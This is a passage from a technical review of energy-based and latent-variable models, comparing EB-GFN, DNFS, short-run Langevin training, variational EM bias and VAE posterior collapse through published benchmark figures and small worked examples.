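| Coupling σ | Grid | No couplings | Both Monte Carlo methods | EB-GFN, Zhang and colleagues | EB-GFN, Tiapkin and colleagues |
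|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 × 10 | 3.9 | 4.8 | 6.1 | 4.93 |
| 0.2 | 10 × 10 | 3.2 | 4.7 | 5.1 | 4.48 |
| 0.3 | 10 × 10 | 2.8 | 3.4 | 3.3 | 4.05 |
| 0.4 | 10 × 10 | 2.5 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 3.26 |
| 0.5 | 10 × 10 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.72 |
| −0.1 | 9 × 9 | 3.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 | 3.79 |
| −0.2 | 9 × 9 | 3.1 | 4.7 | 5.1 | 3.98 |

The score of 6.1 at $\sigma=0.1$ is very good. It means an error of about 0.002 on couplings of 0.1. As a rough estimate, 2,000 samples leave noise of about 0.011 on each coupling. A learner with that noise on the nonzero couplings, and exactly zero for the absent ones, would have an overall error of about 0.002. All the methods used a penalty that pushes weak couplings towards zero, which suits a grid where 96% of couplings are zero.

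At $\sigma=0.5$ all three methods in the original comparison score the same as a matrix of zeros, probably because the data contain very little evidence about which spins are neighbours. With couplings this strong, nearly every configuration is all +1 or all −1, and a spin opposes its four neighbours with a probability of about $e^{-8}$. The whole dataset would contain about 70 such spins. The tie is therefore not evidence for or against joint training.

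In the scores Zhang and colleagues report, EB-GFN has its largest lead over Monte Carlo at $\sigma=0.1$. This doesn't support their claim that its benefit is clearest for negative couplings, where the distribution has many modes.

The reimplementation does better than the original at strong couplings and worse at weak ones. At $\sigma=-0.1$ it scores 3.79, which is no better than predicting no couplings, while the original reported 5.7. Tiapkin and colleagues acknowledge that their numbers differ from the original's but still describe performance as stable across coupling strengths, which seems generous given the result at $\sigma=-0.1$.

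Both groups also stopped training when the error against the true $J$ was smallest, which is impossible with real data because the true $J$ is unknown. The scores therefore measure how close the energy function came to the truth at some point in training, and it might have drifted away afterwards. The same stopping rule would have given the estimator in the A-and-B example a perfect score, because that estimator started at the true values before drifting.

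Methods without a learned sampler have also been evaluated on this benchmark. *Energy-Based Modelling for Discrete and Mixed Data via Heat Equations* (2024) fits the matrix by comparing the energy of real configurations with that of randomly perturbed ones. It lists EB-GFN's published scores for comparison and marks them as the best in four of the seven settings, those with couplings of ±0.1 and ±0.2.

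### Larger energy functions

The Ising energy function has no hidden layers. For harder data, Zhang and colleagues used neural networks for both components, mixed forward and backward paths equally, and raised $K$ from 1 to $D$ during training.

They tested this on seven two-dimensional patterns, including a spiral, a checkerboard and a pair of crescent "moons", encoding each point as 32 bits. They then removed one component at a time. Without backward paths from real data, the results were slightly worse. On the moons, the sampler's average negative log-likelihood on new data rose from 19.732 to 19.746 nats (a model that gave all 32-bit strings equal probability would score 22.18). Without the gradual increase in $K$, every negative sample was a fresh draw, and the training loss quickly diverged on both patterns they tried. On a dataset of handwritten digits, removing either component made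 training diverge.

The Ising tests had neither ingredient, so the only experiments that compare the learned energy function with a known one used a setting that failed when the energy function was a neural network. They are decent evidence that joint training can find the right couplings when the energy function has a simple, correct form, but much weaker evidence about deep energy functions.

EB-GFN had a better test likelihood than Gibbs-With-Gradients on three of four sets of binary images. On the fourth, a fixed version of the MNIST digits, it scored 102.43 nats against 99.36 for Gibbs-With-Gradients (lower is better). Adding a normalization layer to the sampler's network improved EB-GFN's score to 89.48, so the quality of the sampler seems to have been a major limit. For these images, the researchers kept the version of the model with the best likelihood on held-out validation images,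 a stopping rule that doesn't require knowing the true distribution.

### One network for the energy and the flow

EB-GFN keeps the two networks separate, whereas Bengio and colleagues propose the shared parameters mentioned earlier. Besides policies, a GFlowNet can learn a *flow*, or unnormalized probability, for each construction step. They define a finished object's energy as minus the logarithm of the flow for the step that ends construction at that object.

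Agreement at the last step then holds by construction for any parameters, so it is no longer evidence that the sampler has learned anything. The flow into a finished object must still equal the flow out of it. If the balance loss can change the reward as well as the inflow, training can move both to a compromise value, as in the A-and-B example. A stop-gradient would not fully prevent this because the layers are shared. The passage suggests alternating sampler and energy updates, by analogy with generative adversarial networks, which train a generator against a network that tells real data from generated data. It does not specify how many sampler updates each energy update needs, and it reports no experiment.

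The same passage extends joint training to hidden causes. The energy function now scores a pair $(x,h)$ of an observation and its cause, and the gradient of the loss for an observed $x$ becomes

$$\sum_h P_T(h\mid x)\,\nabla_\theta E_\theta(x,h)\;-\;\sum_{x',h}P_T(x',h)\,\nabla_\theta E_\theta(x',h),$$

where $P_T$ is the distribution of the sampler's finished objects. In EB-GFN the sampler affects only the second sum, and the first comes from fixed data. With hidden causes it affects both, because it fills in the cause of every real observation. A sampler that always picked the same cause would lower the energy of that cause on all the data, as in the mixture that lost one of its causes. An accept-or-reject test on the negative samples would not catch this, since the error is on the data side.

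### Learning data and labels together

Training the reward separately prevents it from adapting to the sampler, but this can also go wrong. In *Consistent Training via Energy-Based GFlowNets for Modeling Discrete Joint Distributions*, Ekbote, Jain and colleagues (2022) trained a classifier on the two moons dataset, treating each moon as a class. They then froze the classifier and trained one GFlowNet per class with the classifier's confidence as the reward. The samples were noisy and did not resemble the moons.

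They suggest that the classifier was overconfident far from its training data. The reward was probably also the wrong quantity. By Bayes' rule, the density of points in a class is proportional to the classifier's output times the overall density of points. The reward left out the overall density, so even a perfect classifier would have rewarded places where there were no data.

Their alternative, JEB-GFN (joint energy-based GFlowNet), treats the label as one more part of the object. For the moons, the sampler builds a string of 33 bits, 32 for the point and one for the class, and the energy function scores the whole string. Training follows EB-GFN, including the $K$-step proposals and the accept-or-reject test, except that the sampler's loss uses only forward paths. With this method, the samples followed the two moons. The interaction between the components helped here because the energy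 update raised the energy wherever the sampler strayed from the data, a correction that the frozen classifier did not receive.

The main application was designing antimicrobial peptides, short protein sequences that kill microbes. Ekbote and colleagues trained on 3,219 known antimicrobial sequences and 4,611 others, then used a separate scoring function (the "oracle") to rate the best 100 sequences from each method. JEB-GFN averaged 0.858, against 0.753 for a GFlowNet with a separately trained reward. Its sequences were also about twice as different from one another (33.5 against 16.4 on the diversity measure). After ten rounds of proposing, scoring and retraining, JEB-GFN reached 0.922, slightly below the 0.932 of the GFlowNet with a separate reward, though its sequences remained more diverse.

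These results support the sampler. The oracle is independent of both networks, so they can't have raised its scores by adapting to each other. None of the peptide figures measures whether the energy function is accurate, for instance whether it gives the right odds that a sequence is antimicrobial.

### Weighting the sampler's draws

Ou, Zhang and Li (2025), in *Discrete Neural Flow Samplers with Locally Equivariant Transformer*, keep the alternating scheme but change the sampler and the correction. Their sampler, DNFS, starts from random bits and flips them one at a time, at rates that a neural network sets. They replace the accept-or-reject test with *importance weights*. Each draw's contribution to the energy gradient is weighted by the ratio of its path's probability under the target to its probability under the sampler. If the sampler produces some vectors twice as often as it should,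 each of them gets half the weight.

With enough draws, the weighted average approaches the right gradient for any sampler that can reach every vector. A poor sampler makes the estimate noisier, because a few draws get most of the weight, but it no longer pulls the energy function towards a fixed wrong answer, as the faulty sampler did with the two spins. With a finite number of draws, some bias remains, and a mode that the sampler almost never reaches still contributes nothing.

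Ou et al. and Zhang et al. both ran experiments on the seven two-dimensional patterns and scored each network separately. The table gives the maximum mean discrepancy (in units of 0.0001), a distance between generated and real samples, where lower is better.

| Pattern | EB-GFN energy | EB-GFN sampler | DNFS energy | DNFS sampler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two spirals | 0.585 | 0.583 | 2.553 | 0.603 |
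| Eight Gaussians | 0.068 | 0.531 | 1.429 | 0.070 |
| Circles | 0.160 | 0.305 | 0.897 | 0.527 |
| Moons | 0.186 | 0.121 | 2.808 | 0.223 |
| Pinwheel | 1.298 | 0.492 | 1.733 | 0.524 |
| Swiss roll | 0.459 | 0.274 | 0.731 | 0.388 |
| Checkerboard | 9.138 | 1.206 | 6.168 | 0.716 |

The sampler is often closer to the data than the energy function it is supposed to imitate. In EB-GFN, we would expect this if the energy function had adjusted to the sampler's flaws. Zhang and colleagues instead suggest that a GFlowNet's built-in bias toward regular structure lets it do well "even with a not-so-good reward function". The gap could also come from how they measured it, since they drew the energy function's samples with a Markov chain, which can get stuck on patterns with separate clusters, such as the checkerboard.

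Likelihood gives the opposite ranking for DNFS, with the energy function ahead of the sampler on all seven patterns. Some of that gap may also come from measurement, since Ou and colleagues describe estimating the sampler's likelihood through a lower bound. Their main comparison with other methods uses the energy function's likelihood and the sampler's discrepancy. On the two spirals it lists 20.118 nats and 0.603, but neither network achieves both numbers. The sampler scores 20.947 nats on likelihood, and the energy function scores 2.553 on discrepancy.

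Even with this choice, EB-GFN had the better likelihood on four of the seven patterns and the better discrepancy on five. Ou and colleagues think EB-GFN's accept-or-reject test may explain this, and leave adding one to DNFS for future work. They also say DNFS has difficulty with very high-dimensional data and does not yet extend beyond binary variables.

Ou and colleagues separately tested a GFlowNet on fixed energy functions, without joint training. It sometimes missed modes on patterns such as the checkerboard. It also failed to match the true distribution of energies on a 10 × 10 Ising grid with $\sigma=0.1$, the setting where EB-GFN's learned couplings were closest to the truth. Perhaps they trained their GFlowNet less well, as often happens with a competitor's method, or perhaps the couplings can come out nearly right with a flawed sampler, given the penalty and the stopping rule. The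 published results aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

Dai and Du describe a more radical change, *energy-inspired models*, which remove the mismatch by defining the model as the distribution the sampler produces. In one version, the sampler draws several candidates from a simple distribution, weights them using the energy function, and keeps one at random in proportion to its weight. Training adjusts the energy function and the candidate distribution together to raise a lower bound on the likelihood of real data under the model. Because the energy function is only one part of the sampler, $\exp(-E(x))$ need not be proportional to the model's probability of $x$. That probability has to be worked out from the whole sampling procedure.

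## Energy models whose samples look right while the energy is wrong

EB-GFN has a separate sampler network. Many energy-based image models instead draw their negative samples with a Markov chain that follows the slope of the energy function itself. Every update to the energy function therefore also changes the sampler, so the weight route is always present. In 2019, statisticians at UCLA found that such training could produce realistic images from an energy function that was badly wrong about which images were probable.

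### The training loop

In *On the Anatomy of MCMC-Based Maximum Likelihood Learning of Energy-Based Models* (2019), Nijkamp, Hill and colleagues studied energy functions that are convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters.

1. Draw a batch of real images.
2. Start a batch of chains from random noise, from real images, or from the images where earlier chains stopped (*persistent* chains).
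3. Move each chain $L$ steps by Langevin dynamics,

$$x_{\ell+1}=x_\ell-\frac{\varepsilon^2}{2}\nabla_x E_\theta(x_\ell)+\varepsilon z_\ell,$$

where $z_\ell$ is fresh Gaussian noise. Each step moves the image slightly downhill in energy and adds noise of scale $\varepsilon$.

4. Lower the energy of the real images and raise the energy of the images at the ends of the chains.

If the sampling steps are small and the chain is long enough, the images are samples from the model and step 4 is the maximum-likelihood update. For images, a long enough chain can take a very large number of steps. Researchers ran much shorter chains and treated the results as if they were samples from the model.

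A companion paper, *Learning Non-Convergent Non-Persistent Short-Run MCMC Toward Energy-Based Model* (Nijkamp, Zhu and colleagues, 2019), explains what this training fits. As with fresh draws in EB-GFN, step 4 stops changing the energy function on average when the energy gradient has the same average over the real images and the negative samples. Here the negative samples are the output of exactly $K$ steps from random noise, so the model's own density does not appear in this condition. Training adjusts $\theta$ until the output of the $K$-step chain matches the data, much as it would adjust a generator with $K$ layers that share their weights. Nijkamp and colleagues call the result "a wrong sampler of a wrong model", but they argue that the short chain is a good image generator and propose keeping it and discarding the density. On a dataset of celebrity faces, their 100-step chain had a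 Fréchet Inception distance (FID, a distance between the statistics of generated and real images) of 23.0, against 32.7 for DCGAN, a generative adversarial network.

### The same fault with a single number

Suppose each observation is one number from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.15. The energy function is $ax^2/2$, which has the right form, and the correct value of $a$ is $1/0.15^2$, or about 44. The chains start from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and use a noise scale of 0.01. Each step multiplies $x$ by $c=1-\varepsilon^2a/2$ and adds noise, so the variance after $K$ steps is

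$$c^{2K}+\varepsilon^2\,\frac{1-c^{2K}}{1-c^2}.$$

Training adjusts $a$ until this variance equals the data's variance, 0.0225. The samples at the end of the chain then follow the data distribution exactly, whatever the chain's length, but the learned density, $\exp(-ax^2/2)$, does not match it.

| Steps in the chain | Standard deviation of the samples | Standard deviation of the learned density |
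|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.15 | 0.017 |
| 100 | 0.15 | 0.051 |
| 500 | 0.15 | 0.106 |
| 2,000 | 0.15 | 0.149 |

With 100 steps, $a$ is about 388 instead of 44. The energy has to be this steep to reduce the samples' standard deviation from 1 to 0.15 in 100 steps. If the chain runs for another 100 steps, the standard deviation falls to 0.055.

The companion paper's measurements on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, follow the same pattern. As the training chain lengthened from 5 steps to 100, the average slope of the energy along it fell from 7.78 to 0.49. The number of steps times the slope changed much less, from 39 to 49. The distance between a random-noise image and a CIFAR-10 photograph is roughly 42, so training seems to have set the slope to the value that carries the chain from noise to the photographs in the available steps. Nijkamp and colleagues give this explanation in the *Anatomy*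 paper and add that the chains' paths are nearly straight.

### Running the chain for longer

If the energy function is right, real images are typical samples from its density, so a sampling chain that starts at a real image should keep producing realistic images however long it runs. Nijkamp and colleagues tested this on photographs of flowers, adding an accept-or-reject step like EB-GFN's to keep the long chains accurate.

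One model, trained with 100-step chains from noise, produced realistic short-run samples. In long runs, its images became oversaturated and unlike any flower in the dataset, and their energy was much lower than that of the real photographs. The energy function therefore gave most of its probability to images that do not occur in the data. A second model, trained with the settings described below, kept producing realistic flowers in long runs.

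They found the same fault in every earlier convolutional energy function they examined, including a 2019 model of ImageNet photographs. In the companion paper, a model of faces trained with 100 sampling steps also produced oversaturated images when sampling ran longer.

The *Anatomy* paper does not state how long the long chains were, and it judges the photographs by their appearance and energy. The two-dimensional experiments are stronger evidence because the true densities are known. With 100-step chains started from noise and a noise scale of 0.01, the samples matched the true density, but the learned density was far too concentrated. With persistent chains of 500 steps and a noise scale of 0.125, the learned density was close to the true one.

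The training loss would not have revealed the fault. This loss is the difference between the average energy of the real images and that of the negative samples. Nijkamp and colleagues found that it reaches about zero after a few updates and then oscillates, whether or not the chains converge. The balance residual was just as uninformative for hypotheses A and B.

Passing the long-run test is weaker evidence than failing it. Even long chains rarely cross between separate groups of images, so a chain that starts at a photograph of a rose may produce roses indefinitely. That chain can't show whether the model gives roses the right share of the probability, or whether it also gives high probability to a distant group of nonsense images.

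### What made the density valid

The settings of the two image models differed in several ways.

| Setting | Good samples, false density | Realistic long-run images |
|---|---|---|
| Start of each chain | Random noise | One of 10,000 stored images from earlier chains |
| Steps per update | 100 | 500 |
| Noise in each step | None | Scale 0.015 |
| Optimizer | Adam | Plain stochastic gradient descent |

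Without noise, a sampling chain only moves downhill in energy, so an energy function that is ten times too steep can still guide it to the right place. Adding noise constrains the steepness, because the slope has to balance the noise. Nijkamp and colleagues recommend a noise scale near the standard deviation of the data in its narrowest direction, which seemed to be about 0.015 for 32 × 32 images with pixel values from −1 to 1. With little or no noise, every chain length of 100 steps or more gave a false density.

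In the one-number example, with a noise scale of 0.125, the chain's position after a few steps no longer depends on where it started. The learned density then has a standard deviation of 0.132, which is still slightly too narrow because the steps are coarse. An accept-or-reject step would remove that error.

Even with the right noise level, short chains gave a false density. Chains started from random noise needed about 20,000 steps per update. Storing the images between updates, which makes the chains persistent, reduced this to 500. But persistent chains did not help when the noise level was too low, because their samples easily reached lower energy than the data. Training then flattened the energy function towards a constant, which assigns every image the same probability.

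The Adam optimizer, which adapts the size of each parameter's updates, improved the short-run samples but seemed to prevent the model from learning a valid density. Plain gradient descent worked only with a low enough learning rate. A likely reason is that the stored chains can't keep up with a quickly changing energy function, although the paper does not test this.

The companion paper has a theoretical argument for longer chains. Suppose the energy is a weighted sum of fixed features and training adjusts only the weights. Let $p^*$ be the best density of this form, and $q$ the output of the chain after training. Then

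$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p_\theta)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p^*)+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p^*\,\|\,p_\theta).$$

The left-hand side is the sampling error, and the last term is the error of the learned density. Neither term on the right can be negative, so the density's error is never larger than the sampling error. This holds because the data fix the average features of $q$. If the chain also reaches its stationary distribution, the energy function must be right.

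The paper concludes that longer chains are better because each step reduces sampling error for a fixed energy function. However, training with longer chains produces a different energy function, so this is a reason to expect improvement but doesn't prove it.

### Chains that become too short during training

Decelle, Furtlehner and Seoane (2021), in *Equilibrium and non-Equilibrium regimes in the learning of Restricted Boltzmann Machines*, found the same fault in restricted Boltzmann machines, whose energy function is much older and simpler. These machines have a layer of binary units for the data and a layer of hidden binary units, with connections only between the layers. The researchers trained them on handwritten digits and other datasets, using chains of 10 to 10,000 steps from random starts, and then sampled from them for up to 100,000 steps.

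After long training, the samples were best when the sampling chain was about as long as the training chain, and they got worse as the sampling chain ran longer. A machine trained with 10-step chains produced reasonable digits after 10 sampling steps, but too many 1s after many more. Decelle and colleagues describe the machine as memorizing the length of its training chain.

They also measured the *mixing time*, the number of steps a chain needs to become independent of its starting point, and found that it grew throughout training. Chains of 10 steps were too short after about 1,000 updates, chains of 500 steps after about 10,000, and chains of 10,000 steps after about 100,000. An energy function can therefore pass the long-run test early in training and fail it later.

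Persistent chains were a less reliable remedy here. With 10 steps per update, they produced a machine that had a high estimated likelihood but drew proper digits only after very long sampling. They needed about 1,000 steps per update to match the best digit samples from the machine trained with 10 steps from random starts.

Decelle and colleagues also found the mixing time by running one set of chains from random starts and another from real data, and recording when the two produced samples of the same quality. This is a stricter test than a long run from the data alone, since chains from random starts can end up in regions that chains from the data never visit. They also suggest a warning sign that can be checked without looking at images, when the model assigns its own samples a much higher likelihood than it assigns the data.

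In *Explaining the effects of non-convergent MCMC in the training of Energy-Based Models*, Agoritsas, Catania and colleagues (2023) later showed analytically that short non-persistent chains can reproduce chosen statistics of the data perfectly while the model's equilibrium distribution does not. They checked their predictions on a convolutional energy function and a Boltzmann machine.

### Energy-based training in 2025 and 2026

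Short chains remain common. *Minimal-Dissipation Learning for Energy-Based Models* (2025) describes them as a successful way to save computation, and notes that after any finite time their samples do not match the model's distribution.

Several recent methods train the energy function on more than its own negative samples. *Energy Matching* (2025) adds an objective that moves noise towards the data, and finds that an energy function trained only on negative samples has sharper and less globally consistent low-energy regions. *Projected Energy Matching for Generative 3D Priors* (2026) keeps a frozen teacher network as an anchor throughout training and uses negative samples only to refine the energy near the data.

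Researchers also differ on whether to aim for a valid equilibrium. *Graph Energy Matching* (2026), on generating molecules, ends sampling with an accept-or-reject phase to ensure the correct long-run distribution. *Learning Graph Energies for Finite-Time Generation* (2026) instead fixes a pretrained sampler's starting points and proposals, learns only the energy used to accept or reject those proposals, and defines its objective on the output after $K$ steps. *Energy Generative Modeling* (2026) recommends analysing where to stop noise-free sampling, because it tends towards mode collapse if it continues.

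The original scheme has also improved a lot. In *Scaling Transformer Energy-based Models For High Quality Image Synthesis*, Lee, Gladstone and Du (2026) trained a 609-million-parameter energy function on ImageNet with negative samples from its own 40-step chains, then sampled from it with chains of different lengths. Precision is roughly the share of generated images that resemble real ones, and recall is roughly the share of real images that resemble generated ones.

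| Sampling steps | FID (lower is better) | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 7.63 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 60 | 3.82 | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| 80 | 4.72 | 0.81 | 0.51 |

An FID of 3.82 is better than comparable diffusion models achieve without guidance (a technique that trades diversity for quality). But the samples keep losing diversity as the chain runs longer, and the FID is best at 1.5 times the chain length used in training and then worsens, much as it did for the Boltzmann machines. Lee and colleagues treat this as a useful way to balance quality and diversity, which is fair for an image generator. If the energy function is meant to give probabilities, though, the continued loss of diversity is evidence that the old fault persists, because a chain that samples a valid density should not keep doing so.

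Lee and colleagues use a step size of 500 with noise of scale 0.05, but correct Langevin sampling from $\exp(-E)$ at that step size would need noise of scale 32. The chain therefore targets a far more concentrated distribution than the one the energy function defines. They chose these values by experiment and call the sampler "efficient but biased".

An added loss is meant to reduce the mismatch between the sampler and the energy function. It favours samples that have low energy and differ from one another, and a stop-gradient prevents it from lowering the energy directly. But the sampler has no parameters of its own, so the loss still changes the energy function through the last sampling step, the only step the gradient flows through.

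One of their tests, which involves no sampling, measures how often the energy function gives a photograph from ImageNet lower energy than one from another dataset. The rate averaged 0.717 over four datasets, against 0.549 to 0.598 for three diffusion models and 0.5 for chance. The energy therefore reflects something about which images are typical, but multiplying every energy by ten would leave this score unchanged, so it can't detect a density that is too concentrated.

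Lee and colleagues show chains of up to 120 steps, three times the training length. The images are still sharp and recognizable at that point, but the paper does not report what the model produces after several thousand steps.

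## Variational autoencoders and the bias of approximate expectation-maximization

The energy functions in the previous section adapted to their sampling chains as a side effect of training on the chains' output. Training a model with hidden causes on the evidence lower bound (ELBO) encourages this kind of adaptation directly. The ELBO is the log-likelihood minus the sampler's divergence from the model's posterior. Both terms depend on the model, so an M-step can raise the ELBO by fitting the data better or by moving the posterior towards the sampler's current distribution.

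With an exact sampler, the divergence is zero, which is its minimum, so to first order a small change to the model doesn't affect it and only the likelihood matters. With an imperfect sampler, the ELBO can rise while the model fits the data worse, if the divergence falls by more than the log-likelihood does.

### A correlation that shrinks

In *Two problems with variational expectation maximisation for time series models*, Turner and Sahani (2011) studied this bias in models where each hidden state depends on the previous one. They showed that approximate expectation-maximization gives systematically wrong parameters even in simple models of this type. They were also surprised to find that a cruder approximation can give less bias than a more elaborate one.

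A model with only two moments is enough to show the bias. Suppose the hidden values $x_1$ and $x_2$ each have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation $\lambda$ is the only parameter to learn. Each observation is a pair of readings, one of each hidden value, with added noise of variance $r$. The sampler draws $x_1$ and $x_2$ independently of each other given the readings, and is otherwise as good as possible. Its divergence from the model's posterior is

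$$D(\lambda)=-\tfrac12\log\left[1-\left(\frac{\lambda r}{1+r-\lambda^2}\right)^2\right],$$

which is zero at $\lambda=0$ and grows as the correlation gets stronger. The true correlation is 0.8, and the data are unlimited.

| Noise variance $r$ | Correlation learned with an exact sampler | Correlation learned with the independent sampler |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.36 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.05 |

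With $r=1$, moving from 0.8 to 0.36 lowers the average log-likelihood by 0.03 nats per pair but lowers the divergence by 0.19 nats, so the ELBO rises by 0.16. The bias is worse with noisy readings because the posterior then depends more on the correlation between the hidden values, which the sampler can't represent.

If the model starts at the true correlation with $r=1$, the product $x_1x_2$ averages 0.80 over exact posterior draws but 0.56 over the independent sampler's draws, which the M-step trains on. The M-step then fits a weaker correlation, the next E-step uses that weaker correlation, and the correlation keeps falling until it reaches 0.36.

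More data would not help, since the table already assumes an unlimited amount. *Aggregated Posterior Predictive Checks for Generative Modeling* (2026) separates this kind of error from the errors caused by a model of the wrong form and by a finite sample. *Indirect Variational Inference* (2026), which applies the method to models of people's earnings over time, shows that the bias near the true parameters depends on how fast the divergence changes with the parameters and on the curvature of the ELBO. The size of the divergence doesn't matter by itself, so a cruder approximation can cause less bias. For example, a sampler whose divergence was 10 nats at every parameter value would cause no bias, while one whose divergence was 0.2 nats at the true parameters and zero elsewhere would cause some.

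The remedy in that paper builds on indirect inference, an older method from econometrics. Indirect inference applies the biased estimator to the real data and to each dataset simulated from the model at many parameter values. It then picks the parameter value whose simulated data give the same biased estimate as the real data. In the example with $r=1$, the real data give 0.36, and simulated data give 0.36 only when the correlation is 0.8, so the method returns 0.8. The method relies on the model having the right form and on different parameters giving different biased estimates.

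### How far decoders adapt to their encoders

A *variational autoencoder* (VAE) trains both components on the ELBO at once by gradient descent. Its *encoder*, the hypothesis sampler, takes an observation $x$, such as an image, and returns a distribution $q(z\mid x)$ over a hidden code $z$, usually an independent Gaussian for each dimension. Its *decoder* is the likelihood estimator $p_\theta(x\mid z)$. The prior over codes is usually a fixed standard normal distribution.

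In *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders*, Cremer, Li and Duvenaud (2018) measured how far encoders' distributions were from the decoder's posterior. They estimated the true log-likelihood with long sampling runs that did not depend on the encoder, then subtracted the ELBO. The gap was 2.77 nats per image on MNIST digits, 7.28 on Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and 52.22 on a simplified version of the CIFAR-10 photographs.

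They then split each gap in two by optimizing a separate Gaussian for every image. The gap that remained was due to the Gaussian form, and the part that this optimization removed was due to the encoder network, which uses one set of weights for all images. On the photographs, the network accounted for 37.47 of the 52.22 nats. *Instance-Adaptive Parametrization for Amortized Variational Inference* (2026) uses a second network to adjust the encoder's weights for each input, in order to reduce this part.

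The Gaussian form did surprisingly little harm, and Cremer and colleagues traced this partly to the decoder. They trained some models with a Gaussian encoder and others with a flexible one, which reshapes a Gaussian through learned transformations. For each trained decoder, they then looked for the Gaussian and the flexible distribution closest to its posterior. The table gives the remaining divergences in nats, derived from their published bounds.

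| Images | Encoder used in training | Closest Gaussian | Closest flexible distribution | Decoder's log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Gaussian | 1.43 | 1.00 | −89.80 |
| MNIST | Flexible | 24.60 | 1.44 | −88.94 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Gaussian | 3.06 | 1.45 | −97.47 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Flexible | 35.05 | 1.69 | −97.41 |
| Simplified CIFAR-10 | Gaussian | 14.75 | 3.29 | −816.9 |
| Simplified CIFAR-10 | Flexible | 41.06 | 1.60 | −820.56 |

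A decoder's posterior is nearly Gaussian if the decoder was trained with a Gaussian encoder, but not if it was trained with a flexible one. The search for the closest Gaussian may sometimes have stopped early, which would inflate the largest measured distances, but the pattern is the same on all three datasets.

The decoder lost very little likelihood by adapting to the encoder. On Fashion-MNIST the two decoders fit the images almost equally well (−97.47 and −97.41), yet their posteriors have very different shapes. The data don't determine which posterior is right, so the encoder's limits determine which one the model learns. This is harmless if the model is only used to generate images, but it matters if someone uses the posterior to infer what caused an image.

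Decoders with more layers adapted better to the Gaussian encoder. On MNIST, the divergence of the closest Gaussian from the decoder's posterior fell from 3.90 nats with no hidden layers to 1.83 with two and 1.63 with four. Likelihood also improved, so this is not evidence that larger decoders are less accurate. But a small gap between encoder and decoder is weaker evidence of a good encoder when the decoder is large.

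Early training also matters. Cremer and colleagues normally gave the encoder's entropy (the spread of its codes) no weight at first and raised the weight gradually. When they gave it full weight from the start, training with even the flexible encoder produced a decoder whose posterior was close to Gaussian (within 2.73 nats on MNIST and 2.92 on Fashion-MNIST). The Fashion-MNIST decoder also fitted the images about 5.5 nats worse.

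In another experiment they froze a trained decoder and fitted new encoders to it. A deliberately weak encoder, with no hidden layers, was 45.13 nats from the frozen decoder's posterior. The decoder's log-likelihood stayed at −84.70 because it does not depend on the encoder.

### Posterior collapse

In *posterior collapse*, the decoder ignores the code and the encoder returns the prior for every input. The sampler then matches the posterior exactly, and the divergence in the ELBO is zero. But the posterior is the same for every image or sentence, so the code carries no information about the input. The mixture whose two causes both ended up at 0.5 was a small example of this. Hu and colleagues use the same term for a different fault, in which the sampler misses modes.

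Collapse is common when the decoder can do without the code. A network that writes a sentence one word at a time can predict each word fairly well from the words before it. An equivalent way of writing the ELBO shows why such a model has little reason to use the code:

$$\text{ELBO}=\mathbb{E}_{q(z\mid x)}\big[\log p_\theta(x\mid z)\big]-D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z\mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

The second term penalizes the encoder for every nat of information it puts into the code. Encoding that information improves the objective only if the decoder already makes good use of it.

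In *Lagging Inference Networks and Posterior Collapse in Variational Autoencoders*, He, Spokoyny and colleagues (2019) argued that the encoder falls behind the decoder early in training. They generated 20,000 artificial ten-word sequences from a known model and trained a VAE with a one-dimensional code on them. For each of 500 held-out sequences, they tracked how the mean of the decoder's posterior compared with the mean of the encoder's distribution.

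The decoder's posterior means and the encoder's means both started near zero. The decoder's means then spread out, so the decoder had begun using the code, while the encoder's means stayed near zero. Eventually the decoder's means returned to zero. In their explanation, the likelihood pulled the decoder away from collapse, but the divergence pulled it back towards an encoder that had not moved.

Their remedy is to update the encoder repeatedly before each decoder update, until the ELBO stops improving, which usually took 30 to 100 encoder updates. They return to ordinary training once the information in the code, measured on held-out data, stops rising, usually within five passes through the data. The model and the objective stay the same. Hu and colleagues' loss threshold follows the same principle.

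He and colleagues tested this on two text collections, from Yahoo and Yelp, and on OMNIGLOT, a set of handwritten characters. In the table, NLL is the negative log-likelihood per held-out example (lower is better), and "code" is the encoder's average divergence from the prior. Both are in nats. Annealing means raising the weight on that divergence from a low value to one.

| Model | Yahoo NLL | Yahoo code | Yelp NLL | Yelp code | OMNIGLOT NLL | OMNIGLOT code |
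|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same kind of decoder, no code | 328.0 | – | 358.1 | – | 89.73 | – |
| Ordinary VAE | 329.0 | 0.0 | 358.3 | 0.0 | 89.41 | 1.51 |
| VAE with annealing | 328.6 | 0.0 | 357.9 | 0.0 | 89.21 | 1.97 |
| Extra encoder updates | 328.2 | 5.6 | 356.9 | 3.4 | 89.05 | 2.51 |
| Extra updates with annealing | 326.7 | 5.7 | 355.9 | 3.8 | 89.11 | 2.36 |

On both text collections, the ordinary VAE collapsed completely, with or without annealing, and the extra encoder updates prevented this. The improvement in fit was small. On Yahoo, the extra updates alone did slightly worse than a decoder with no code (328.2 against 328.0), and beat it only when combined with annealing. A model that uses its code and one that doesn't can therefore have nearly the same likelihood, and small differences in training can determine which one results.

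Permanently lowering the weight on the divergence also prevented collapse, but it worsened the fit. On Yahoo, a weight of 0.2 gave a code of 19.1 nats but raised the NLL to 332.2.

Training with the extra encoder updates took about 2.2 times as long as ordinary training on Yahoo and OMNIGLOT, and 3.7 times as long on Yelp. Limiting the inner loop on Yelp to ten encoder updates per decoder update lost much of the benefit, leaving 1.1 nats in the code. *A Batch Normalized Inference Network Keeps the KL Vanishing Away* (2020) accepts the diagnosis but considers the extra updates too slow, so it changes the encoder network instead.

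### Whether the likelihood itself prefers collapse

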